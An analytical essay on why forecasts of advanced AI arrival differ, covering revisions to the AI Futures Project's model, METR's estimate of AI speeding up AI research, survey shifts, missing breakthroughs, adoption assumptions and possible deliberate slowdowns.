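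Most of the change in the forecast at the end of 2025 came from revisions to the forecasting model rather than from events. The new version put full automation of coding three to five years later. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding, partly because the old version had left out diminishing returns. METR's report then suggested that AI was already speeding up research more than the new version allowed. Much of the forecast's move later and then earlier again therefore came from different estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody outside the companies had measured well until October 2026.

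The AI 2027 scenario has held up fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. But in November they estimated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. If so, we would expect benchmark results to be ahead too. They may be soon, or the true speed-up may be nearer the bottom of METR's range.

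A forecaster who moves a date by three years within ten months can't know it very precisely, but we would expect someone who follows the evidence to revise in both directions. The big surveys have only moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that, between surveys one year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. If respondents can predict that next year's survey will give an earlier date, they should already be giving an earlier date.

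### Why the dates are decades apart

Differences in definition don't explain much of the gap between 2027 and 2050. LEAP's definition is strict, but TED-AI has to be more capable. It must match the top experts on virtually all tasks, while LEAP requires 90th-percentile performance on 90% of tasks. LEAP also requires a limit on cost, a product on sale and the agreement of most of the panel, which together might add a few years. The date of the survey doesn't explain much either. When LEAP's panel began answering in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about mid-2029, already more than twenty years before the panel's.

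Definitions matter far more when one forecaster means AI that can do office work and another means AI that can do every job, or a robot. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual forecasters change their minds, compares their forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that this definition doesn't fit some of their forecasts well. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely even after they agree on a definition.

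The question of whether strong AI still needs major inventions could account for most of the twenty years. If inventions as big as the transformer keep arriving about every nine years and two are missing, the median date would be in the mid-2040s, allowing time for development. If three are missing, it would be in the mid-2050s. LEAP's dates fit that range, though its experts may not have reasoned this way. An expert who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 can give at most a 20% chance that existing methods will produce it by then.

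Hassabis believes strong AI still needs breakthroughs, yet he gives an early date for it. At the same rate of invention, the chance of one more breakthrough within five years is 43%, and the chance of two is 11%. If strong AI is equally likely to need one or two, the chance of having the required breakthroughs within five years is 27%, without allowing any time for development. To think strong AI likely within five years, he must expect the missing breakthroughs to be smaller than the transformer or to be found faster.

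Kokotajlo expects any missing ingredient to be found faster. He wrote in December 2025 that deep learning had overcome most of its supposed limits, but that continual learning and data efficiency might be real ones, and that AI might be only a small part of the way to human level on either. He doubted that AI needed them to automate AI research. Much larger versions of existing systems might do that with notes, regular retraining and what they learned from thousands of copies at work, and they would then find whatever was still missing. On this view, a missing ingredient would delay strong AI by months instead of decades. Mowshowitz reports that even Dwarkesh Patel, despite his complaint about learning on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

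In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the step from a SAR to TED-AI. A system could be superhuman at AI research, where experiments give quick results, and still lack the data to learn medicine or management. METR's report covers only AI research, so it is not evidence against a stall at that step. Tadepalli's objection is the strongest one to the 35% to 65% figure, and the AI Futures Project itself called its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

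Tadepalli also doubts that AI deserves so much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not in computing power for experiments, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more of it. Doubling the usual amount would by itself speed up overall progress 1.24-fold. Tadepalli had earlier found it plausible that AI made researchers seven times as fast. By the formula Kwa used, such researchers could lose 91% of their computing power for experiments and still match their pace before AI, and Tadepalli suspects that few at Anthropic would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to avoid going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30%. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold, though it leaves out any speed-up that GPT-5.2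 already provided.

Forecasts also differ, though by less, because they make different assumptions about adoption. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, which excludes one that a company keeps for its own research. Some forecasters also extrapolate the growth in AI companies' revenue, although every earlier industry that grew as fast eventually levelled off. In late 2025 that revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would take it to $100 trillion, most of the world economy, by the end of 2031.

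A deliberate slowdown could matter much more. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, whereas LEAP's panel was predicting what will actually happen, including the effects of any laws or treaties. Someone who thinks TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 at full speed, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, should put the overall chance at 40%. The delay could also be long. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence for ten years when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.
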